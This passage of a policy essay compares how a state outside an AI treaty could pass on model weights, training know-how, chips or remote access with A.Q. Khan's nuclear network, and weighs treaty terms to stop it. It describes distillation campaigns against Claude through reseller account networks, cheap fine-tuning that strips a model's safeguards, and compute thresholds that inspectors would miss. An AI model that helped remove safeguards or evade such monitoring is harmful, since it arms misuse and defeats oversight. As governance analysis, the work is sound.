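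A buyer of weights can also check that the copy is complete by comparing its checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, with the seller's. The Libyans, by contrast, did not notice the gaps in their bomb design. A matching checksum would not show whether the seller had tampered with the model before copying it.

The recipient then needs hardware to run the model, and a single server may be enough. The weights have to fit in the chips' memory. Nvidia's B300, an advanced AI chip, has up to 288 gigabytes, so four could just hold a one-terabyte model. A standard server with eight has about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves room for the working memory that each conversation takes up. Each chip can read roughly 8 terabytes a second from its memory, so the eight together could read the whole model up to 64 times a second. Each pass through the model produces one token, a piece of a word, for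 every conversation the server is handling. In practice the server would be slower, but it could probably still serve dozens of users at once. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, it would take 37 minutes to send over the same link and need two such servers.

Outsiders would probably not notice the transfer of a model, because it would look like any other large encrypted transmission, with no crates to search or uranium particles to swab for. They also could not reverse it, because a government that promised to delete the model could secretly keep a copy.

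### Training know-how

Training know-how includes the code for a training run, how to choose and prepare the data, the settings that keep a long run from failing, and a record of what did not work. It is similar to the drawings, manuals and courses that Khan's network sold. The recipient still has to find the chips, data and money, and then train the model for months.

AI companies guard this knowledge closely, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave it a high level of access but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". It had commercial reasons for the redactions as well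 as any security concerns, but it evidently thought that even a written summary could help a rival.

Employees carry much of the know-how in their heads, and they can legally change jobs. Some also take documents. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Khan similarly had legitimate access at FDO and took papers about how to build centrifuges.

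Even strict secrecy may not hold for long. Hatz summarizes a 2022 study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who examined how Soviet spies got past the security of the American bomb project. Ord concluded that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

A recipient can learn from AI training methods faster than from Khan's centrifuge drawings. Engineers can test a training method on a small model in hours or days, whereas Pakistan's engineers needed years of breakdowns to correct their centrifuges. Training know-how probably also goes out of date sooner. Urenco's centrifuge designs of the early 1970s were still worth buying in 1987, but AI developers change their methods from one year to the next.

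### Chips

Of the things such a state could pass on, chips most resemble the goods Khan sold, because they are shipped as freight and a large project needs a great many of them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and American prosecutors have described smuggling methods similar to those Khan's shippers used.

In March 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment of a server manufacturer's co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. No court had yet tested the charges. According to the indictment, the men had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, with false papers that named the company as the final user. A shipping firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.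 Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there in a few weeks in the spring of 2025, about five times what American officials say Libya paid Khan's network over ten years.

The defendants also allegedly deceived inspectors by filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which looked like the real ones but did not work. An inspector who only counted boxes would have found nothing wrong. According to the indictment, security cameras filmed the broker and an associate preparing for a US Commerce Department inspection by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies.

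Other cases follow a similar pattern:

- Three people allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to send to China through Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.
- Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers containing B300 chips. They called a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure", as China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reported.
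- Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported the arrest of a California company owner over servers worth more than $300 million.

By December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* had compared five American prosecutions involving seemingly legitimate companies, relabeled goods and transit through Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department has since said that advanced chips sent to five countries will need licenses, with an exception for some American businesses.

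All these cases concern buying, and none shows a state reselling smuggled chips. Khan was also buying in the 1970s, but Pakistan's discarded P-1 centrifuges later gave him a stock to sell. Data center operators replace their chips as better ones come out, so a holdout could end up with a similar surplus, along with shippers who know how to move it.

Chips are much easier to control at the source than centrifuge parts. Khan's contractors could make casings and flanges in ordinary workshops. Sastry and colleagues note that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Once chips leave the factory, however, they are harder to track than nuclear material, because they give off no radiation for a border guard to detect and leave no particles that could reveal where they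 have been.

A chip sale is at least partly reversible, since a government can seize chips and the recipient cannot copy them. Chips also fail eventually, so the recipient must return to a seller for more. A large data center uses so much power that it is hard to hide, but a recipient could hide a few servers in an office building.

### Paid remote access and what customers keep

A holdout might prefer to sell access to a model and keep the weights at home. The customer sends requests over the internet and receives answers, so it needs no advanced chips of its own. This is a little like the help with assembly and operation that Khan's network offered, except that Khan had only a few specialists and one model can serve thousands of customers at once. It is even more like enriching a customer's uranium at Kahuta, a service Khan is not known to have offered.

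Customers who buy remote access to a model can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Remote access looks like the safest of the four goods because the seller can read the requests and cut off a customer, but the customer keeps the answers already received. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of large-scale distillation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

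That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user might reach. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns because many accounts sent very similar requests about the same few skills, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind answers it had already completed, which makes good training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

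Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers, according to the company. These resellers ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Like Khan's front companies in Dubai, the resellers hid the final customer from the supplier.

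The accusation comes from a competitor that also campaigns for export controls. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it did not publish the underlying records. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Companies also commonly and legitimately use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. The numbers are specific enough to take seriously, but they do not measure how much distillation improved the three companies' models.

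Distillation copies only part of a model's ability, and the recipient still needs chips to train the copy. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that prevent its own models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Someone who has a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing such requests.

Under an AI agreement, technology could leak in this way from a company in a member state to a developer in a holdout, and from there to anyone. Khan's centrifuges took a similar route, from Urenco in the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya.

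### Open release compared with covert sale

Khan sold in secret to a few governments, while the developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, usually lawfully, and has no list of customers. The best nuclear precedent for this is probably the American government's release of Gernot Zippe's centrifuge reports. Engineers who read the reports still had to build the centrifuges, but anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model the same day.

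Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's several estimates of the gap. The gap was around three months on average in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months on its general index of ability. For cyber skills, it estimated a gap of six to seven months in October.

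Estimates of how far open models trail the best ones depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The larger figure may be closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers. On either estimate, a government that cannot train its own models can lawfully obtain one that would have been among the best in the world less than a year earlier.

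Under present practice, a covert sale of weights would put the buyer several months ahead of openly released models and provide any ability that developers never release openly. The sale would be worth much more to the buyer if an agreement stopped companies in member states from publishing restricted models. Models published in a holdout would then become the main lawful source, and the holdout would break no promise by allowing their publication, just as Pakistan broke no NPT promise when Khan sold centrifuges.

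A holdout could also defend such a release more easily than Pakistan could have defended Khan. Hatz lists critics' objections to the nuclear analogy, including that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies do much of the development, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. A centrifuge plant makes reactor fuel or bomb material, while the same AI model might help one person with bookkeeping and another with an attack on a power company. Its developer can truthfully say that most users are harmless.

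Chips can also reach a country through legal sales and smuggling at the same time, and permission to buy some chips evidently does not remove the demand for others. The United States has relaxed its limits on AI chip exports to China, but illegal exports apparently continue (Dent 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*).

### Do copied models soon fall behind?

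A model does not improve after someone copies it, unless the new holder can train it further. Meanwhile the best models advance quickly. METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In their November 2026 update on largely software tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the trend continues, then t months after someone copies the best available model, the newest models will have a time horizon longer by a factor of

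2^(t / 3.6)

The factor is about 2.2 after four months, 10 after a year and 100 after two years. A buyer who wanted to compete with the leading developers would therefore gain little from a single copy and would need a steady supply of new ones.

The doubling time seems fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error of 10% would still leave the newest models 8 to 13 times ahead after a year. The horizons are less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

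The trend may not hold for practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the trend. If Naam is right, progress on practical work is slower than METR's doubling time suggests, and a copied model stays useful for longer.

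Khan reportedly gave General Beg a similar reassurance about the outdated centrifuges for Iran. But uranium enriched to 90% in an old P-1 works as well in a bomb as uranium from a newer machine, and better centrifuges in other countries don't raise the threshold for making a weapon.

Some dangers from AI have a fixed threshold of this kind. If a model can guide a small group through making a dangerous pathogen, it can still do so after better models appear, because human bodies do not change as AI improves. Better models might help scientists develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, but those defenses have to exist before the pathogen spreads. A copy of such a model could remain dangerous for many years.

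Other dangers depend on what AI the opponent has. A military planning system two years out of date may be little use against an army with the newest one. Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix weak points before an older model exploits them, but the fixes protect only users who install them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks, had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce. The attacks worked even though the model was six or seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

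Sastry and colleagues consider this balance between attack and defense an open research question, and suggest that controls on chips may affect when an ability spreads more than whether it spreads. The delay is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare. If an ability becomes dangerous at a fixed threshold, the months before it spreads matter more than how far the copy later falls behind.

### Do scarce chips limit the recipient?

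A buyer of model weights might have too few chips, much as Libya lacked rotors and gas. The shortage would matter less if the buyer wanted only to run the model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. A server with eight B300 chips could perform perhaps 1.4 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, if each chip reaches 40% of a peak of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. To train such a model on that server would therefore take

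5.8 × 10²⁴ / 1.4 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 4 × 10⁸ seconds

or about 13 years. The same server could load the finished weights and start answering questions within minutes. A recipient with one server thus cannot do what the developer did, but it can use the result.

The number of chips still determines how many copies a recipient can run. If the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case each had eight chips, they could have run about 130 copies of a trillion-parameter model. That would be plenty for a weapons laboratory or a team of hackers. A government that wanted to read all its citizens' messages, run many thousands of AI agents on research, or train a better model would need far more chips. Chip controls therefore protect better against large projects than against those that need only a few good answers.

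They also weaken with time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. Developers with fewer chips have also come close to rivals with more. In Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. GPT-5's training is estimated to have used about eleven times as much computing as Kimi K2.5's, although Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Moonshot may have needed less computing partly because of better methods and partly because of distillation.

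A chip shortage would still limit recipients. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so limits on chips would slow copying as well as training. A state that received both weights and chips from the same holdout, much as Libya hoped to receive a complete plant from Khan, would escape most of these limits.

### Could AI supply the skills Libya lacked?

Libya had full sets of centrifuge drawings but too little of the tacit knowledge needed to use them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that AI may make this less of an obstacle. A language model trained on scientific papers and manuals might guide less experienced staff through steps that once required an expert, and it could advise on cascade design. If so, an AI holdout could help a nuclear program without selling any nuclear technology.

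Allison and Herzog express the contest between hiding and finding such a program as a simple difference:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P is a state's ability to conceal its work at time t, D is the ability of others to detect it, and a positive RAI, or Relative Advantage Index, favors the concealing state. The model starts P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30, in favor of the detectors. P follows a curve that rises steeply before leveling off, while D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. These numbers are assumptions rather than forecasts, but the model illustrates how detectors could lose a large lead between two steps.

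Montgomery takes the opposite view, that states may find it hard to fit new technologies into their nuclear programs. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is already in general commercial use, so most governments will have people who know how to work with it. Their answer is persuasive about using the software but less so about the rest of a nuclear program. In Libya, for example, advice from a model would not have repaired the laboratory equipment or made the staff come to work.

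A capable model might still have helped Libya avoid some expensive mistakes. Libya could have used it to check the delivery lists against the drawings and find that the rotors were missing, or to learn early that the conversion plant was incomplete. A model would have more trouble helping with problems on the workshop floor, because much of a machinist's skill lies in handling the metal, and when a rotor crashes there is little time to ask for help.

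Models are getting better at practical tasks as well. Epoch AI tested them on 60 photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind. This suggests that models are getting better at recognizing what is wrong with a half-built object. The test provides little direct evidence about centrifuges, because a rotor that has to survive very high speeds tolerates much less error than furniture does.

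This kind of help would probably matter most to a small, competent team, such as Iran's three centrifuge researchers before 1993. They already knew enough to ask the right questions, so an AI model that could answer them might have done more to speed up Iran's program than to rescue Libya's. They would also have needed a model without safeguards, which is easier for a state to get if it has the weights than if it relies on a company that monitors its customers.

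## Which terms could keep an AI holdout from supplying others

Reagan included a ban on transfers among the limits he set for Zia in 1982, but nobody arranged to check what left Pakistan. Washington also soon showed that it would forgive breaches of the other limits. Zia's promise did little to restrain Khan, who ran his laboratory almost without supervision. A ban on transfers from an AI holdout would therefore need a way to detect them, a penalty known in advance, and a government willing to impose it even when it wants the holdout's help with something else. The ban would also have to bind the holdout's companies, laboratories and staff, because the leader who makes the promise may not control them.

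### What proposals say about states that stay out

No AI treaty in force contains such a ban. The only binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024, covers AI systems in general and creates no duties aimed at general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have drafted a much stricter treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans at every mental task until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Several of the draft's 15 articles deal with non-members or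 with people who might help them:

- Article I reserves powerful AI chips for members. Non-members "are denied such access for the safety of the Parties".
- Under Article VI, any sale of AI chips or chip-making equipment to a non-member "has a presumption of denial".
- Article VIII tells members that they "must not assist, encourage, or share prohibited research".
- Article X leaves members "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI work in non-member countries.
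- Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against a state developing or deploying superintelligence, "whether a Party or a non-Party". They range up to military strikes on AI hardware.

These provisions mostly keep technology from reaching a holdout and do much less to stop a holdout from passing it on. No article specifically covers the transfer of a trained model's weights, and a holdout that only sold a finished model would probably not trigger Article XII. The draft leaves this out because its purpose is to stop new training. Scher and colleagues concede that if running an existing model could cause a catastrophe, the agreement would have to control its use as well.

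Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang come closer to a rule on transfers in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), though they worry more about terrorists than holdout states. They suggest that governments agree "to prohibit the release of models exceeding certain capability thresholds", such as the skill of an expert virologist. Their proposal covers publication but not private sales between governments.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO's members and China sign an agreement while some less capable states do not. If one of those states obtained enough chips to catch up, members might want to leave in time to stay ahead. Finke therefore recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data center has taken so far. This calculation does not account for copying, since an outsider with a suitable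 server could receive a leading model's weights in under an hour.

### Six instruments and their gaps

The table compares six possible terms by their effect on each of the things a holdout could pass on.

| Instrument | Weights | Know-how | Chips | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-transfer pledge | Covers sale and publication, but is hard to check | Covers documents better than departing staff | Inspectors could count them, if admitted | Only if the pledge limits who may buy |
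| Security for stored weights | Stops thieves and many insiders, but not a government that sells | Protects files, not memories | No effect | No effect on paying customers |
| Chip sales with location checks | No effect on copying | No effect | Catches moves abroad, but misses older and home-made chips | Could shut down the holdout's service |
| Duties on members | Keep lawful firms from using a banned model, but miss private copies | Reach members' citizens working abroad | Reach resellers and shippers | Block open purchases, but miss disguised ones |
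| Inspection in member states | Finds large users and misses small ones | May reveal banned training methods | Finds large undeclared clusters | Shows who rents members' chips |
| Rewards for restraint | Give the holdout something to lose | Can keep researchers in other work | Can replace income from resale | Can replace some customers |

### A pledge from outside the agreement

A state can accept some of a treaty's rules without joining it. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by its principles and accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. They propose a similar arrangement for AI, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

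An AI holdout could likewise keep its own models and promise not to supply them to others. The promise would have to cover gifts and publication as well as sales, and specify which foreign customers may use the models remotely. A domestic law with criminal penalties would also bind company directors and engineers. Pakistan had no such law in force when Khan confessed.

The pledge would be hard to verify. Inspectors could examine the access records of the servers that hold the weights, but a government could keep another copy elsewhere. The best evidence of a sale might come from a defector or from the buyer. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, members promise asylum to people who report violations, and they could extend that offer to a holdout's engineers.

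The penalties should start small, because a government that needs the holdout's cooperation is more likely to refuse visas to a laboratory's managers than to break off relations. Under the Solarz amendment, Reagan had to either end all aid to Pakistan or waive the punishment, and he waived it. Article XII of the MIRI draft lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans as steps to try before force.

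### Security for the stored weights

Security standards would guard against a second Khan, an insider who takes or sells files without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend limiting access to staff who need it, vetting new employees and watching for insider threats. They aim only to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, because they do not think a company can keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services. Trying could take years and would drive away many foreign researchers.

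Khan's security officers reported to him, and whoever enforces the standard must not report to the laboratory's director in the same way. Requiring two people from separate organizations to approve every copy of the weights would also help, but it would not stop a government that wanted to sell them.

Members could help a holdout secure its weights without approving of its program. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russia's enriched uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar program. But such help requires trust. Hatz describes a study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and exposed sensitive information on both sides. A holdout might suspect that foreigners helping to secure its weights would steal them.

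### Chip sales on condition

A chip's response time can help show where it is. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a known landmark within two milliseconds is at most about 200 km away. Hendrycks and colleagues write that comparing delays from several landmarks can locate a chip within tens to hundreds of kilometers, usually close enough to identify the country. A dummy server like those in the American smuggling case would give no valid answer.

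They also suggest chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews a digital license. This would make a penalty easier to impose, because the supplier would only have to let the license lapse. But in 2025 Scher and colleagues expected that chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take another two to five years to develop. Even then, the controls would not affect a holdout's older chips or those it made itself.

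Retired chips need their own rule, because Khan's first stock came from centrifuges that Pakistan no longer wanted. Under Article V of the MIRI draft, surplus and broken chips "continue to be treated as functional chips" until officials certify their destruction. The article binds only members, but a seller could put the same condition in a contract with a holdout.

Such a contract requires letting the holdout buy chips, which Article VI would normally forbid. A complete embargo slows the holdout's own program but leaves no license to withdraw if it starts supplying others. The American cut-off of aid to Pakistan in 1990 had the same drawback. Conditional sales make more sense for a holdout that can already train dangerous models, and an embargo for one that cannot.

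### What members would have to do

Much of Khan's supply chain ran through NPT members whose governments had not controlled their companies. Article VIII of the MIRI draft is meant to close that gap by prohibiting members from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that these duties would still apply to people who move abroad, so a researcher who left a member state for a holdout could face arrest.

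Members would also need to refuse models that someone had supplied covertly. The closest measure in these proposals is the team's suggested import ban on AI services developed in non-member countries, which would stop a bank or hospital from openly subscribing to one. But a company could download the weights, rename the model and run it privately. Investigators might identify the copy by checking its output for distinctive patterns, a method called fingerprinting, unless further training had disguised them.

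Governments have begun to apply export law to models as well as chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in January 2025 the United States placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. It withdrew the rule in May, before the main obligations took effect. On 12 June 2026 it required Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July.

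A government can cut off remote access to an AI model within days, but it cannot cut off a model that runs on a holdout's computers. Ending remote access would also do some harm to the government's allies and its own citizens.

### Inspecting large computing sites

The MIRI draft requires members to put any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared site open to inspectors. The limit would make large training runs hard to hide, but someone who only wanted to run a copied model could stay under it. Four newer B300s have 1,152 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, and the four B300s have about as much computing power as nine H100s, so they fall under both limits. A larger model such as Kimi K3 would not fit on them.

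If members suspect a hidden site, they can request a challenge inspection, and the state concerned must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft's executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must agree unanimously. A holdout has no duty to let anyone in, so these inspections could find a buyer in a member state but not the seller.

The draft would let outsiders rent chips in member states under supervision, though Scher and colleagues note that members could also ban this. One argument for allowing it is that a holdout's companies have less need to buy smuggled chips if they rent supervised ones, and the rental records show what the companies are doing.

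### Rewards for restraint

The MIRI Technical Governance Team would offer new members access to shared computing clusters for socially beneficial work, with technical and financial help for poorer countries. Under Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz summarizes, participating states would similarly share the benefits of AI widely, while regulating their own developers and limiting nonparticipating states' access to essential inputs.

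Both plans reward joining, so a state that will never join needs a separate reason not to supply others, such as a yearly quota of chips that continues as long as no one finds evidence of a transfer. The quota would not detect transfers by itself, and it would fail if the sellers ignored evidence of one.

Rewards can also go to individuals. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work to make them less likely to sell their skills. A similar fund for AI researchers might prevent some transfers of know-how that export inspectors would miss.

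### If a holdout published the weights

A company in a holdout might train a trillion-parameter model that members have agreed not to build, and announce that it will publish the weights. Members may have some warning before the release. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its full weights by 27 July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

During those eleven days, a no-transfer pledge would be most useful if the holdout's own law already made publication a crime, because the company's directors would then risk prosecution. Members could threaten to stop renewing chip licenses or offer a larger quota in return for not publishing. They could also order websites under their jurisdiction not to host the file. Security standards would stop an employee acting alone but not a release the company had approved. Inspectors would have no right to enter the company's offices.

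The company might accept a delay for testing more readily than a ban. British and American government institutes published an assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills on 23 July, four days before the weights were due for release. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A longer waiting period would give software makers more time to fix the weaknesses such tests reveal.

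Once the weights are public, the options for containing them shrink quickly. Copying them takes about 13 minutes on a fast connection. If everyone with a copy kept sending it to one new recipient at a time at that speed, the number of copies would double every 13 minutes and exceed 8,000 within three hours. Few people have such connections, so the real spread would be slower, but removing the original file a day later would not remove the copies already made.

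Withdrawing chips or rewards could then punish the holdout and perhaps deter the next release. Members could still legally bar their banks, hospitals and cloud companies from using the model, and inspectors could find anyone running it on a large scale. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, but think it is feasible to prevent large modifications. Their draft bans using more than 10²³ operations to train older models further.

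Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers compromised them with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Even a more thorough attempt would be small. Suppose someone trains the model on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each and repeats them ten times, which makes a million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

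6 × 10¹² parameters × 10⁶ tokens = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is less than a thousandth of the 10²² operations at which the draft starts requiring monitoring. A server with eight B300s could do it in about seven minutes, if it had enough memory for the training method. Inspectors looking for large training runs would miss it.

### Who would bear the cost of the controls

Controls like these could leave most countries permanently dependent on a few. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centers and only 30 of them offer AI chips. Elsewhere, a downloaded model is often the only one that a government or university can adapt to its language and keep under its control. If leading states restrict such models and offer nothing in return, Gomes expects people to turn to unsupervised copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulators.

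The argument is strongest for ordinary models, which have wide benefits and limited misuse. It is weaker for a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen, because a single user could harm people in every country. A threshold based on dangerous skills, such as the virology test that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, would leave most open models unrestricted. Governments would still have to agree on who runs the tests, and a holdout would probably not trust examiners chosen by its rivals.

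Countries might also reject an agreement if they fear it would entrench another country's dominance. Hatz reports that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

Restrictions can also encourage other countries to build their own versions, and each new developer would be another possible source of leaks. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others, and Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. After the 2026 order on Anthropic's models, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

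Woodward and Rogoyski also describe the American limits on exporting strong encryption, which the government had largely abandoned by 2000 because the knowledge had spread through publications and free software. Published model weights spread the same way. Unpublished weights are easier to control, because a programmer could write encryption software from a textbook but could not recreate a leading model without a great many chips.

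A holdout may refuse every term. Members could then deny it chips, punish companies that deal with it and, as a last resort, attack its data centers. An attack might stop a training run, but it could not destroy copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere. The threat of an attack might even cause a transfer, if the holdout sent its weights to a friendly state for safekeeping.

### The case for bringing holdouts in early

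Some would conclude from Pakistan instead that members should concentrate on getting capable states to join before those states have much to give up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers this the best way to prevent the problems that outsiders cause. A new member accepts inspections and the same duties as everyone else, and one that joins early does so before its laboratories and suppliers depend on exports.

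Under the NPT's 1967 cut-off, Pakistan could join only by giving up its weapons. An AI agreement with a similar fixed date would present the same choice to any state that crossed the limit afterwards. An agreement could instead let latecomers keep an existing model under inspection, as long as they trained nothing more powerful and passed nothing on to others. But if the terms were too generous, other states might race to build a model before joining.

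Early membership alone would not have been enough, since Iran and Libya belonged to the NPT when they bought from Khan. A government might also join to obtain chips and then leave. Scher and colleagues worry about this, so their draft requires the executive council's unanimous approval before even a member can buy chip-making equipment. The draft also requires a state that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT suggests that a determined government might keep the chips and accept the sanctions.

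Pakistan also probably would not have joined while India stayed out, whatever it was offered. Rival states may have to join an AI agreement together, and if one refuses, a no-transfer pledge may be the most that members can get from its rival. Members would then have to give the pledging state enough chips to make the pledge worth keeping, but fewer than it would receive by joining.
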